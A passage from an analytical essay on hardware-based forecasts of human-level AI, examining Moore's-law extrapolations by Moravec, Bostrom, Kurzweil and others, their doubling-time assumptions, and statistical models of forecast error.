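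Tuomi's case looks stronger at first on speed and price. The MIPS ratings of Intel's processors rose only about tenfold in ten years, a doubling time of more than three years. But he counted every model Intel listed, including some designed for low cost or low power, whereas a buyer who wanted a brain's worth of computing would choose the best value available. He also collected economists' estimates of how fast computer prices were falling, adjusted for improvements in quality, and concluded that the evidence did not support the popular claim that the cost of computing halves every 18 months.

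That conclusion depends on a conversion that appears to be wrong. Berndt and colleagues, whose estimates Tuomi used, found that quality-adjusted desktop prices fell by about 41% a year between 1994 and 1999. Tuomi converts this to a halving every 24 months, which is what one gets by treating a 41% fall in price as a 41% rise in what a dollar buys. But something that falls by 41% then costs 59% of its old price, so a dollar buys 1/0.59, or 1.69 times as much. At that rate prices halve in under 16 months. All his conversions of price falls have the same problem:

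| Desktop computers | Yearly fall in price | Halving time Tuomi gives | Halving time the fall implies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1976–1989 (Berndt and colleagues) | 18% | About 50 months | 42 months |
| 1989–1994 (Berndt and colleagues) | 34% | About 28 months | 20 months |
| 1994–1999 (Berndt and colleagues) | 41% | 24 months | 16 months |
| 1995–2000 (Pakes) | 17% | 53 months | 45 months |

With the arithmetic corrected, the 1990s average on Berndt's figures is close to the popular 18 months. Another series that Tuomi cites, for microprocessors alone, shows prices falling by an average of 35% a year from 1985 to 1996, or by half every 19 months. So 18 months was a reasonable description of the 1990s, when Bostrom and Moravec were writing, but a bad description of the 1980s.

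Tuomi's broader complaint still holds after the correction. The rate of price decline more than doubled between the 1980s and the late 1990s. In the microprocessor series, prices fell 12% in 1988 and 66% in 1995. Pakes, using a different method on almost the same years as Berndt's last period, got a halving time nearly three times as long. For Bostrom's sixteen doublings, a halving time of 16 months gives a wait of 21 years, and one of 45 months gives a wait of 60 years. Neither halving time is quite the right one to use, because these indexes track the price of a whole desktop computer, including its disk drive and screen, based on what buyers pay for its features. Operations per dollar could grow faster or slower than those prices fall.

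Kurzweil published a reply to Tuomi in 2003. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, he fits the twentieth-century data on calculations per second per $1,000 with a curve whose growth rate rises over time. His argument therefore allows the doubling time to change, provided that it gets shorter in the long run. Berndt's desktop prices fit that pattern, but in Tuomi's transistor counts up to the Pentium II the doubling time gets longer.

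A forecast that relies on a steepening curve also needs a stronger assumption than one that extends an existing trend. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations per second around 2023, and one cent to buy the same around 2037. The price would fall a hundred-thousandfold in fourteen years, which means computing per dollar would double about every ten months. Moravec's shortest doubling time was 12 months, and he had only a few years of data for it. Kurzweil's dates therefore depend on computing sustaining a pace that nobody had yet seen it sustain. Computerwoche printed a timeline of his that put the $1,000 machine in 2020 rather than around 2023.

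According to AI Impacts, Moravec wrote in 2009 that cost reductions had slowed since 1990, that a home computer offered about 10,000 MIPS, and that closing the gap to brain-scale hardware would take another 20 or 30 years. That gap was 13.3 doublings, so he was now assuming one doubling every 18 to 27 months. AI Impacts knew of no evidence for the slowdown and thought 2015 prices were in line with his earlier chart.

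### Whose computer

If computing power is proportional to spending, halving the budget delays the date by one doubling time. Moravec put the biggest supercomputers of 1998 within a factor of a hundred of the brain and expected their successors to pass it within a decade. Such supercomputers cost about $20 million each. Going from $20 million to his $1,000 machine takes 14.3 more doublings, or 14 to 21 years at the rates he and Bostrom used. This difference is larger than the one between their two brain estimates.

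The formula also assumes that the budget stays constant. In his history of AI, Moravec wrote that general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to an AI program barely moved from 1 MIPS because researchers kept buying cheaper machines. In the 1960s they used computers costing a few million dollars, in the early 1980s a $100,000 Vax, and a few years later a $10,000 workstation, all of which ran at around 1 MIPS. By 1990 a low-end personal computer offered as much for $1,000. For thirty years, falling prices had gone into more and cheaper computers, and AI researchers were no closer to having brain-scale hardware.

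In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Hanson (1998) asked which researcher's computer was supposed to set the pace of AI. If it was the median researcher's, he argued, funders could speed up the field by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing everyone else, and he asked whether Moravec would recommend that. If it was the best computer that anyone in AI had, Moravec needed to say what that was between 1960 and 1990. Hanson believed that some AI researchers had used Connection Machines, a kind of parallel supercomputer, before 1990.

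Moravec replied that AI had never been able to afford a serious supercomputer, even by pooling decades of its funding. The Connection Machines had been little use. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running a robot-mapping program on one with 4,096 processors, but never got more than about 40 MIPS because the program kept waiting for data to pass between processors. His desktop workstation ran at 20 MIPS. He calculated that giving the equipment of 99% of AI sites to the other 1% would have multiplied each remaining site's computing power by a hundred. He equated that with about seven years of progress, which is consistent with computing power doubling every year, since a hundredfold increase takes 6.6 doublings. But he thought the political fallout would have cut funding by 90%.

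Hanson pointed out that by this logic the cut would still have been worth it, because a tenth of the money spread over a hundredth of the researchers gives each of them ten times as much. Moravec then conceded that in extreme cases something other than computing would hold researchers back, and a few days later he offered a simple model. It has 1,000 researchers, each costing $100,000 a year and using a workstation that costs another $100,000. The workstations start at 100 MIPS and the cost of computing halves every year, so they reach 10^8 MIPS, and full AI, in year 20. Firing half the researchers to double everyone else's computing brings the date forward to year 19. Keeping 125 researchers, with eight times as much computing each, brings it to year 17, and keeping ten, each with a $10 million supercomputer, brings it to year 14.

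In the model, firing 99% of the field gains six years, but Moravec doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error in fourteen years to make use of the extra time. He reallocated only the money for computers, and spending the saved salaries on hardware too would gain at most about one more year. He never chose between the median and the best machine. He thought AI needs both computing and attempts, so a field with more of one can make do with somewhat less of the other.

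Hanson called this the start of a model. To finish it, Moravec would need a production function, which would give the rate of successful trials for any combination of computer speed and number of researchers. Without it, nobody could work out the best plan. If researchers could work in any numbers without getting in one another's way, the best plan would be to stop all research now and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Nobody would recommend that, which suggests that the date when hardware becomes cheap enough matters less than Moravec's claims implied.

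Hanson also doubted that faster computers had driven AI progress in general. Many AI researchers had avoided the fields Moravec cited, such as chess and speech recognition, because they seemed to be limited by processing power. Those researchers had chosen problems limited by how much a program knows, and had blamed slow progress on the amount of knowledge they had to encode. Moravec answered that human intuition takes trillions of operations per second as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge. That leaves open how long accumulating the knowledge would take, and the hardware formula doesn't include that time.

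Another commentator, David Villa, asked why nobody would spend $20 million to show that human-level machine intelligence was possible, when physicists spent far more to test one theory of particles against another. Moravec thought the project would need hundreds of millions of dollars and that too few people expected it to pay off. He added that computing power grows only linearly with money but exponentially with time, so he was content to work patiently towards AI around 2020 rather than campaign for a crash programme that might bring it a few years sooner. This fits the formula, in which multiplying the budget by ten saves 3.3 doublings, or a little over three years at one doubling a year.

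In 2015, AI Impacts instead compared the hourly cost of hardware with the hourly cost of a person. It estimated that one FLOP/s of computing cost about 10^-13 dollars an hour. Hardware matching Moravec's brain estimate, which AI Impacts had converted to 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, would therefore cost about $3 an hour. A $1,000 machine that lasted a few years and worked a 40-hour week would cost about $0.16 an hour, although its work might be worth several hundred times more. AI Impacts expected someone to build such a machine by the time the hardware cost $1 million, a price that three years of work at $50 an hour would roughly justify. Raising the acceptable price a thousandfold brings the date forward by a bit over a decade. Moravec was right that a machine has to cost less than the person it replaces, but $1,000 is far below that limit, so AI Impacts' rule seems better than his.

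The speed of the chosen machine is also uncertain. Sandberg complained in the same commentary that MIPS ratings are very sensitive to the test program and processor design. Moravec answered that the test suites he used usually agreed to within a factor of two. If so, the error is usually no more than one doubling, which is small for this calculation.

### The forecasts side by side

Bostrom's *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2000) used what he called a conservative doubling time of two years and found that the best supercomputer would reach his upper estimate of 10^17 ops before 2019. Three years earlier, he had used a faster doubling time but got a later date, 2024. The new date was earlier because he started from Blue Gene, which IBM expected to complete around 2005 at more than 10^15 ops. Reaching 10^17 ops from there takes 6.6 doublings, which end in 2018. The fastest computer in 2000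 performed about 10^13 ops, and starting from it at the same rate would have given a date of about 2027. Going from 10^13 to 10^15 ops in five years requires doubling every nine months, so his forecast assumed growth much faster than Moore's law until 2005 and applied the conservative rate only after that. The Blue Gene/L running in October 2005 had attained 2.6 × 10^14 ops, and at Bostrom's rate that shortfall adds about four years.

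In his 2007 book *Beyond AI*, J. Storrs Hall expressed the operations per second of computers and brains as powers of ten and used the exponents as ratings. The brain has up to 10^11 neurons, with up to 10^4 connections each, firing up to 10^2 times a second, so its rating is 11 + 4 + 2 = 17. He reduced this to 16 because the brain does not run at full capacity all the time. A top-end PC of 2007 rated about 11. Hall took Moore's law to add 2.5 to the rating every decade at the same price, which is a doubling about every 14 months. At that rate, closing the 5-point gap would take two decades, so he expected cheap human-level computing in the late 2020s. Other estimates of the computing power needed were lower. Hall put the average of Moravec's estimates at 13.5, and he gave a rating of 11 to the view of the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who insisted that existing computers were adequate.

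Hall's best guess was the 13.5, and he had predicted $1,000 machines of that power for around 2020. Two years later he wrote that he had not accounted for graphics processors, chips designed to draw images that programmers had learned to use for general calculation. About $500 now bought a couple of trillion floating-point operations per second. At that price, a Moravec-scale machine needs some sixteen cards, or about $8,000, which he considered within a hobbyist's reach. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, had raised a similar possibility in his 1998 comments on Moravec's paper, guessing that less than $6,000 of reprogrammable chips, added to a good desktop computer, could match Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS without being restricted to chess. Moravec agreed that specialized hardware sometimes helped but thought its advantage might not last. A change in the kind of chip can matter as much to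 the formula's result as years of steady doubling, and extending the old trend line does not predict when such a change will come.

In their 2008 study of brain emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when $1 million would buy enough hardware by extending two trends, one for ordinary retail computers and one for supercomputers. For an emulation of individual neurons and their spikes, AI Impacts quotes their dates as 2042 on the retail trend and 2019 on the supercomputer trend, a 23-year difference from the same brain estimate. The spacing of their dates implies that retail computing doubles about every 23 months and supercomputing about every 13. Supercomputers had an advantage because each new one could have more processors as well as faster ones.

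| Forecast | Target per second | Machine | Doubling time | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bostrom, 1997 | 10^14 ops | Best supercomputer | 12 or 18 months | 2004–2008 |
| Bostrom, 1997 | 10^17 ops | Best supercomputer | 12 or 18 months | 2015–2024 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 ops | $1,000 computer | 12 months at the time of writing | 2020s |
| Bostrom, 2000 | 10^17 ops | Best supercomputer | 24 months after 2005 | Before 2019 |
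| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 calculations | $1,000 of computing | Shortening, to about 10 months after 2023 | About 2023 |
| Hall, 2007 | 10^16 ops | Cheap computer | About 14 months | Late 2020s |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s | $1 million of retail hardware | About 23 months | 2042–2087 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s | $1 million, on the supercomputer trend | About 13 months | 2019–2044 |
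| AI Impacts, 2015 | 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s | Hardware at $100 an hour | About 14 months | About 2009 |
| AI Impacts, 2015 | 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s | Hardware at $100 an hour | About 14 months | 2027–2055 |

Several of these dates fall in the 2020s, but this is weak evidence for that decade because the agreement comes from choices that happen to offset one another. Moravec reached the 2020s with a low brain estimate and a small budget. Bostrom reached 2024 with a brain estimate a thousand times higher and the most expensive computer in the world. If Moravec had used Bostrom's upper estimate and kept his $1,000 machine, he would have needed ten more doublings, which would have moved his date to the late 2020s at 12 months per doubling, or to around 2042 at 18 months.

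A single date also does not show how uncertain the inputs are. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) uses the same formula with a range for each quantity, measured per dollar. It estimates that hardware at the time delivered between 0.3 billion and 30 billion FLOP/s per dollar, and that matching a brain at the cost of a $100-an-hour worker would take between 4 billion and 130 billion. It has computing per dollar growing by between 16% and 78% a year. These ranges put the arrival of brain-scale hardware anywhere from 14 years before the estimate was made to 41 years after it. Both extremes assume 16% growth. At 78%, the longest wait falls to under 11 years, so much of the spread comes from the growth rate. Using whole probability distributions instead of end points, AI Impacts settled on a 30% chance that such hardware already existed, a 45% chance that it would arrive by 2040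 and a 25% chance that it would come later, though it was not confident in these numbers.

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) draws random values for the computing requirement, funding, and progress in brain scanning and neuroscience. In the model, emulation has a significant chance of arriving before 2064 if it is feasible at all. A coarse simulation of the brain was usually enough in the runs where emulation arrived early, while computing power more often caused the delay in the late runs.

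## Bostrom's argument that the trend would continue

Extending Moore's law to 2020 or 2030 requires some reason to think that growth will last that long. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom asked what grounds there were for expecting the law to hold. He answered with an inductive argument, taking past growth as evidence that growth will probably continue.

In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom describes half a century in which computing power doubled every eighteen months to two years. This growth had continued through several changes of technology, from relays (in which an electromagnet opens and closes a metal contact) to vacuum tubes, single transistors, integrated circuits, and then very-large-scale integration (VLSI), which puts more than about 100,000 components on a chip. Bostrom saw no reason why the flat silicon chip should be the last of these technologies. He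 expected the silicon technology of the day to reach its physical limit in about 2007, but well-funded researchers were already developing ways past it.

Chip manufacturers used Moore's law to plan their products, which Bostrom took as a further reason to expect it to hold for some time. His last reason was that the brain's neurons work in parallel, so a machine that imitates the brain can divide the work among many moderately fast processors, and its designers need not wait for faster ones.

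Bostrom concluded that the past success of Moore's law gives "some inductive reason" to expect another ten or fifteen years of growth, and that the technologies in development support the same prediction. He saw no direct reason to suppose the law would fail after that. He therefore thought it likely that someone would assemble brain-scale hardware in the first quarter of the twenty-first century.

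Bostrom also argued that the trend could not continue indefinitely. The Bekenstein bound limits how much information a given volume can hold with a given amount of energy. Even a civilization that spread into space at the speed of light would gain volume only as the cube of the elapsed time, and exponential growth eventually outpaces cubic growth. He expected the law to lose credibility long before then. In the version dated 10 December, Bostrom (1997) gave the law "very little credence" beyond the next fifteen years, which he later softened to not much predictive power. For dates after about 2012, he wrote, a forecaster has to look directly at what is physically feasible and accept more uncertainty about timing. A feasibility study can show what people could build if they wanted to, but not when they will build it.

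### Dates beyond the fifteen years

Bostrom's dates for reaching the lower estimate of the brain's computing power, 2004 to 2008, fall within the fifteen years for which he accepts forecasts from Moore's law. His dates for the upper estimate, 2015 to 2024, fall three to twelve years beyond that period, so by his own rule Moore's law cannot support them. He does not comment on the conflict.

Bostrom says there is no direct reason to expect Moore's law to fail after fifteen years. That doesn't help his argument much, because if the past record can't guide forecasts beyond 2012, a lack of reasons to expect failure is not a reason to expect continued doubling every 12 or 18 months. He also expected neuroscientists to find shortcuts, which could make the later dates in his forecast a bit earlier.

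How much the shortcuts must reduce the computing requirement depends on the doubling time. If speed doubled every 12 months, the fastest supercomputer would go from 1.5 × 10^12 ops in December 1997 to about 5 × 10^16 ops fifteen years later, and the shortcuts would only have to halve the upper estimate of 10^17 ops. If speed doubled every 18 months, the machine would reach only 1.5 × 10^15 ops, and the shortcuts would have to cut the requirement 65-fold, which is more than "a bit".

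Bostrom's fifteen-year extrapolation of Moore's law reached Moravec's brain estimate of 10^14 ops even at 24 months per doubling, and Carlsmith's later middle estimate of 10^15 at 18 months. Someone who accepted an estimate in that range did not need the trend to hold after 2012.

By 2000 Bostrom was more confident. He called Moore's law "merely an observed regularity" that could in principle stop at any time, but he did not repeat the fifteen-year limit. He expected hardware to reach the upper estimate of 10^17 ops before 2019, and wrote that human-level computing power would almost certainly arrive well before 2050. The 2050 claim is easier to defend than the 2019 one. The best supercomputer in 2000 ran at 10^13 ops, and reaching 10^17 takes 13.3 doublings. Growth could therefore slow to one doubling every three years and nine months and still reach that level by 2050, provided it did not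 stop before then.

### Counting the transitions

Growth that has continued through several changes of technology seems more likely to continue through the next one, but the number of changes is small and depends on how one counts. Bostrom's list from relays to VLSI contains four. The last, from integrated circuits to VLSI, was hardly a change of technology, since a VLSI chip is an integrated circuit with more components. An integrated circuit is in turn a set of transistors made together, so the switch itself changed only twice, from relay to tube and from tube to transistor.

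Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of the chance of another success from so few cases. With no other information, it puts that chance at (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes and no failures. This is 5/6 after four successful transitions and 3/4 after two. These odds favour Bostrom's argument, but they leave a sizeable chance of failure at the next transition, and a forecast that reaches decades ahead may depend on more than one transition.

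The rule also assumes that nobody chose the cases for their success. People use a trend for forecasting because it has lasted, and a list of technologies drawn up afterwards contains the ones that worked. Moore's 1975 forecast relied partly on a technology that failed, the charge-coupled device, a type of memory chip then in development. He expected these chips to deliver the last gains from clever design before growth slowed around 1980, but they proved too sensitive to natural background radiation, and growth slowed almost immediately.

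The early record also looks smooth partly because Moore chose which chips to plot. His 1975 chart has no chips from 1965 to 1968, because he included only those that came close to the limit of what manufacturers could make, and he had trouble finding any from those years. In 1977 Robert Noyce, who had founded Intel with Moore, reprinted the chart in a widely read article without that explanation, so readers saw what looked like nearly twenty years of uninterrupted growth.

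Moravec's chart of machines built since 1900 is better evidence for this premise, because it tracks computing per dollar through the relay, tube and transistor eras. Growth continued through these transitions, but the doubling time, which a forecaster needs to predict a date, had halved by the late 1990s.

Kurzweil made the premise into a general theory. He held that each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then leveling off as it nears its natural limit. A new technology, or paradigm, then takes over, and the succession of S-curves forms a continuing exponential. In 2001 he wrote that such a shift had already happened at least four times in the history of computing, and he gave three-dimensional circuits as an example of a new paradigm.

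A series of S-curves adds up to steady exponential growth only if each new technology arrives on time and offers a large enough gain. If each technology improves computing per dollar a thousandfold over 15 years before its successor takes over, the average doubling time is 18 months. If the successor is five years late, the average for that period is 24 months. If it arrives on time but offers only a hundredfold gain over the next 15 years, the doubling time becomes 27 months. Kurzweil's theory describes what happened at earlier transitions, but it doesn't explain why the next technology should be ready on schedule or offer as large a gain. It relies on the same few cases as Bostrom's argument to support that expectation.

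### The technologies in development

Bostrom's case was stronger where he named particular technologies. Manufacturers print circuits on silicon by lithography, which uses light to transfer a pattern, and shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. He thought special masks might bring line widths down to 0.13 micrometres with light in the optical range. X-rays or extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) could go further, and an electron beam could write the finest features, though slowly and at high cost. Manufacturers could also add layers to a chip, use larger silicon wafers of up to 300 mm, or switch to a material such as gallium arsenide. In a 1998 postscript, he added Irvine Sensors Corporation's method for stacking chips directly on top of one another, which allows many more connections between neighbouring chips.

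Several of these technologies succeeded. Chipmakers moved to 300 mm wafers within a few years and later sold stacked memory chips in large numbers. EUV reached volume production only in the late 2010s, about a decade after 2007, when Bostrom expected the limit to be reached. Chipmakers could wait for it because they had learned to print lines much narrower than 0.13 micrometres with the older kind of light. Gallium arsenide found uses in radio and optical components, but it did not replace silicon in ordinary processors.

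Bostrom was therefore right that the industry had ways forward, but the list was a poor guide to which of them it would use and when. Predictions of when a technology will reach its limit may be as unreliable as predictions of what will replace it. In the late 1970s, many firms expected lithography with ordinary light to stop being useful by the mid-1980s, and some developed expensive replacements that they turned out not to need yet.

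Bostrom also never estimated how much growth each technology would provide. Going from the 200 mm wafers then in use to 300 mm ones increases the area by a factor of 2.25, a one-time gain of at most 1.2 doublings. Fifteen years of growth at 18 months per doubling requires ten doublings. In 1975, Moore had split past growth into its causes and estimated how much more each could contribute. Without such estimates, Bostrom's list of technologies shows that growth could continue for a while, but not that it would continue at the old rate.

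Bostrom's point about parallel machines protects the forecast against a slowdown in individual processors, which mattered when clock speeds stopped rising in the mid-2000s. But a machine with twice as many processors costs roughly twice as much, so adding processors does not by itself increase the computing that a dollar buys. Bostrom also mentioned a project to obtain 10^13 ops from the computers of a hundred thousand volunteers, and he counted the potential of such schemes as an extra reason to expect growth. Each volunteer would contribute 10^8 ops, about what an ordinary personal computer of 1997 could do. Putting idle machines to work brings a large gain at first, but once most of them have joined, the scheme can grow only as fast as the machines improve.

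### Planning by the law

The idea that chipmakers keep Moore's law true by planning around it has some historical support, most clearly from memory chips in the early 1980s. The cost of making a memory chip fell quickly as production rose, so the first manufacturer to reach the market could cut its prices before its rivals had started. Most American firms were late with the 64K generation because they tried to include techniques intended for the next one. Japanese firms improved the previous design instead and reached the market almost two years ahead. Before foreign competition, such a delay would probably have pushed back the whole generation. Now a firm lost sales if it fell behind the expected pace, and risked losing them if it tried to exceed it.

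This explains how an industry can keep to a schedule, but it covers only part of the record. Moore later said he didn't think anyone was planning a business around his 1975 forecast, and the industry did not identify its pace with Moore's law until about the mid-1980s. Planning by the law therefore cannot explain why growth continued through the moves from relays to tubes and from tubes to transistors. If planning explains the steadiness of the later decades, that steadiness is more fragile, because firms have less reason to spend money on speed once they expect their rivals to be late.

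Manufacturers also have to be able to afford the schedule. In a note, Bostrom reported that a new chip took about 400 engineers, a modern factory could cost over $2 billion, and the industry spent $20 to $30 billion a year on research and development. These sums had been growing, and he warned that progress could slow if funding levelled out, "as it sooner or later will". This qualification is serious enough to belong in the main text. If spending has to keep rising to maintain the rate of improvement, the planning premise holds only as long as sales grow enough to pay for it. Bostrom did not estimate how long that would be.

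### From speed to price

Bostrom had already proposed restating Moore's law in terms of price in the December 1997 version, before clock speeds stopped rising, so he did not make the change in response to a failed prediction. In an August 2000 postscript, he gave the further reason that IBM's planned Blue Gene would get its power from a great many processors working together rather than from dramatically faster ones. He wrote that what matters for predicting superintelligence is how much computing power a sum such as $100 million can buy.

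Stating the law in terms of price makes it more precise in one way, because the price version can fail even while density keeps rising. But it also removes some ways the law could turn out false. If transistors stop shrinking, or processors stop getting faster, the law still holds as long as something else makes computing cheaper.

Bostrom also left the rate open, noting that it was unclear whether the law's doubling time was one year, two years or whatever the latest data showed. If the latest data determine the doubling time, almost any growth will satisfy the law. A testable claim has to fix the rate in advance, for example that the computing power $100 million buys will double every 18 months from 1997, and so grow about a thousandfold by 2012.

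Bostrom did not consistently test the price version of Moore's law, which he had adopted. The 1998 postscript gives both the speed and the price of a new machine, 10^13 ops for $85 million. The original paper's figures were 3 × 10^12 ops for $94 million, so the new machine provides 3.7 times as much computing per dollar. For Blue Gene in 2000 and Blue Gene/L in 2005, he gives only speeds. Record speeds can rise because a government spends more on the record machine, so they don't show whether the price version is holding.

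The restatement also raises a problem for the induction. Density, speed and computing per dollar had grown together until the late 1990s, so the record supported all three versions of the law equally well and gave Bostrom no way to predict which would hold once they separated. He chose computing per dollar because it is the relevant measure for his purpose, but its relevance is not evidence that it would be the trend to continue.

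### The induction as a random walk

Bostrom's fifteen years were a matter of judgement. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, offer a way to calculate how quickly such a forecast becomes unreliable. They treat the price of a technology as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the price changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + shock

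Here y is the natural logarithm of the price, μ is the drift, and K is the standard deviation of the shocks. The shocks are permanent, so after an unusually good year the price continues from its new level, with no tendency to return to the old line. A forecast should therefore start from the latest price rather than from a line fitted to past prices. Bostrom did something similar when he started from the fastest machine of the day.

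A forecaster who estimates the drift from m past yearly changes and predicts the price t years ahead makes an error with variance

K²(t + t²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, whose variances add up to tK². The second comes from estimating the drift. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m, and a forecast t years ahead multiplies any error in that average by t, which multiplies its variance by t². Uncertainty about the drift matters little at first, but it contributes more than the shocks once the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back.

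For transistors, the data give a drift of −0.50 and a K of 0.24. This drift means the price falls by 39% a year, halving about every 17 months. There are 38 yearly prices, so m is 37. At 15 years the variance is 0.24² × (15 + 225/37), or 1.21, and the standard deviation is its square root, 1.10. At 40 years the variance is 0.24² × (40 + 1,600/37), or 4.79, and the standard deviation is 2.19. About 95% of outcomes should lie within two standard deviations of the forecast.

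When Farmer and Lafond tested the model on past data, the squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts. They attribute the difference to autocorrelation, meaning that good and bad years tend to come in runs. The table gives the result with and without their correction, and includes 27 years because that is the time from 1997 to Bostrom's latest date, 2024.

| Years ahead | Expected fall in price | 95% range, simple formula | 95% range, with autocorrelation | Corrected range as years of progress |
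| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 1,800-fold | Within a factor of 9 | Within a factor of 20 | 6 years either way |
| 27 | 730,000-fold | Within a factor of 27 | Within a factor of 90 | 9 years either way |
| 40 | 490 million-fold | Within a factor of 80 | Within a factor of 400 | 12 years either way |

These price errors are large, but they shift the dates only modestly, because transistor prices fall so fast that a factor of 20 is only six years of ordinary progress. Memory chip prices are less predictable. Their K is 0.38, and even the simple formula gives a factor of 33 at 15 years and about 1,100 at 40. Neither series measures the price of a supercomputer, so the ranges only illustrate how uncertain Bostrom's dates were. Still, if the drift is constant, extending the trend for 40 years is less risky than it sounds.

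Farmer and Lafond have good evidence for the model over shorter periods. For 53 technologies, they took each possible past year, fitted the drift to the previous five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, producing 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the corrected formula predicts. Using more past years made the forecasts better, roughly as expected if each technology's drift is constant. That result supports using the slower rates in the longer record rather than Bostrom's 12-month doubling time, which he took from the most recent data points. Beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though there are fewer data for those horizons.

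### When the growth rate changes

The formula accounts for error in estimating the drift, but it assumes that the drift is constant. If growth slows permanently after the forecast, data on past changes will contain no sign of it, and more of that data will only make the forecaster more confident in the old rate.

If the drift of transistor prices weakens from −0.50 to −0.20 ten years into the forecast, prices then halve every three and a half years instead of every 17 months. At 15 years the price is 4.5 times the forecast, which is well inside the 95% range, so nobody could be sure that the trend had changed. At 40 years it is about 8,100 times the forecast, while even the wider range allows only a factor of 400. A moderate slowdown may therefore be no larger than the ordinary errors over 15 years but much larger than all of them combined over 40. This justifies Bostrom's limit, though he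 did not make the argument himself.

Farmer and Lafond recognize that trends can change. They did not model such changes explicitly, but their historical data contain several, so the measured errors already include the effect. They conclude that these breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting impossible. That is reassuring for horizons of up to 20 years, the range of their main tests. Extending the tests to 73 years changed the results little, but few of their series are long enough to contribute to the longer tests.

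Their choice of technologies may also make breaks in trends look rarer than they are. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement over the full record was not statistically significant. A technology that became cheaper for ten years and then more expensive for ten could fail that test, although a forecaster at the midpoint would have seen costs falling and extended the trend. Most of the remaining 53 are chemicals, and only four are computer or electronic hardware.

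The model also leaves out money. An alternative is Wright's law, which says that a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two laws on past data and finds that Wright's law forecasts only slightly better. In most cases both err in the same direction by a similar amount. This is to be expected, because production of most of these technologies has grown exponentially, so the total made has doubled at roughly regular intervals. If production stops growing, Moore's law still predicts the same percentage fall in cost every year, while Wright's law predicts smaller and smaller falls. The past record is therefore little evidence of what happens when the market stops expanding, the case Bostrom considered in his note about funding.

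### Testing the law against a different history

Statistics can show how well a trend has predicted in the past, but not what the trend depends on. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) propose testing a trend with poorly understood causes by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would still have held. If it would not, the trend depends on something the forecaster has left out.

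Armstrong and colleagues first apply the test to a model of Hanson's, which predicts the next great economic transformation from the timing of earlier ones such as farming and industry. The model does badly because the intervals between these transformations look accidental. A different climate could have delayed farming, and Europe might have industrialized later without its large coal reserves. Moore's law does much better, because they find it hard to think of a reliable way to break it as long as technological civilization survives. They allow that the law may need a free market, in which case the test has revealed a hidden assumption.

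If Intel had gone bankrupt in its early years, another company would probably have made similar chips, and if one transistor design had failed, engineers would have tried others. But the Japanese firms that kept the 64K generation of memory chips on time had just finished a joint research programme, to which their government contributed a quarter of a billion dollars. Without the programme, that generation might have come almost two years late, which is about one doubling. A delay of that length would not end the trend, but it suggests that the pace depended on competition and partly on public money, as well as on what engineers could do.

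A trend can also pass the test because nobody knows what causes it, which makes it hard to imagine what would stop it. Hanson's model may fail partly because historians know so much about farming and coal. The test also varies historical events while holding the laws of physics fixed. Physics limits how far transistors can shrink, and imagining a different history of Intel would not show where that limit is. Passing the test is therefore some evidence that past growth was not a lucky accident, but it is little help in predicting when growth will end.

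### When experts thought growth would end

Bostrom also appealed to expert opinion. He wrote that engineers absorbed in immediate problems might find the difficulties staggering, but that experts were widely optimistic that computers would keep getting more powerful for the foreseeable future. Farmer and Lafond urge caution about such opinions because experts share the same information, follow one another and may have an interest in the outcome. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three.

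Expert views from 2008 differed on when Moore's law would level off. *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) introduced The Uncertain Future, a web application that let people build a forecast of AI from their own probability estimates. One question was when Moore's law would level off if nothing disruptive, such as a nuclear war or human-level AI, happened first. Users could read four published opinions and, for three of them, load the developers' interpretation of the expert's view as a probability distribution.

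| Expert | What the expert expected | When growth levels off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gordon Moore, 2005 | Transistors approach the size of atoms, a fundamental barrier, in 10 to 20 years | About 2015 to 2025 |
| Pat Gelsinger of Intel, 2008 | The trend continues through 2029 | After 2029 |
| Ray Kurzweil, 2001 | New paradigms replace old ones as each nears its limit | Not for at least a century |
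| Ilkka Tuomi, 2002 | Consumers stop wanting more and faster chips | No date |

The four were not all talking about the same thing. Moore's remark concerned the size of transistors, which belongs to the density version of the law. In the application, it was taken to mean that computing per dollar would level off at the same time, which follows only if smaller transistors are the only way to make computing cheaper. Kurzweil argued that there are other ways. Tuomi's argument does not depend on physics, since weak demand could stop the growth while engineers still knew how to continue it. As a senior vice president at Intel, Gelsinger knew the company's plans well, but he also had an interest in customers and investors believing that chips would continue to improve.

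Bostrom's fifteen-year period ended in 2012, and growth levels off later than that in all three dated opinions. But he was estimating how long the past record could justify a forecast, and growth could easily continue beyond that. An engineer who knew the next few generations of chips in detail might reasonably look further ahead. Moore, who had that knowledge, said the industry had never been able to see more than two or three generations ahead.

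## Why processor clock speeds stopped rising in the mid-2000s

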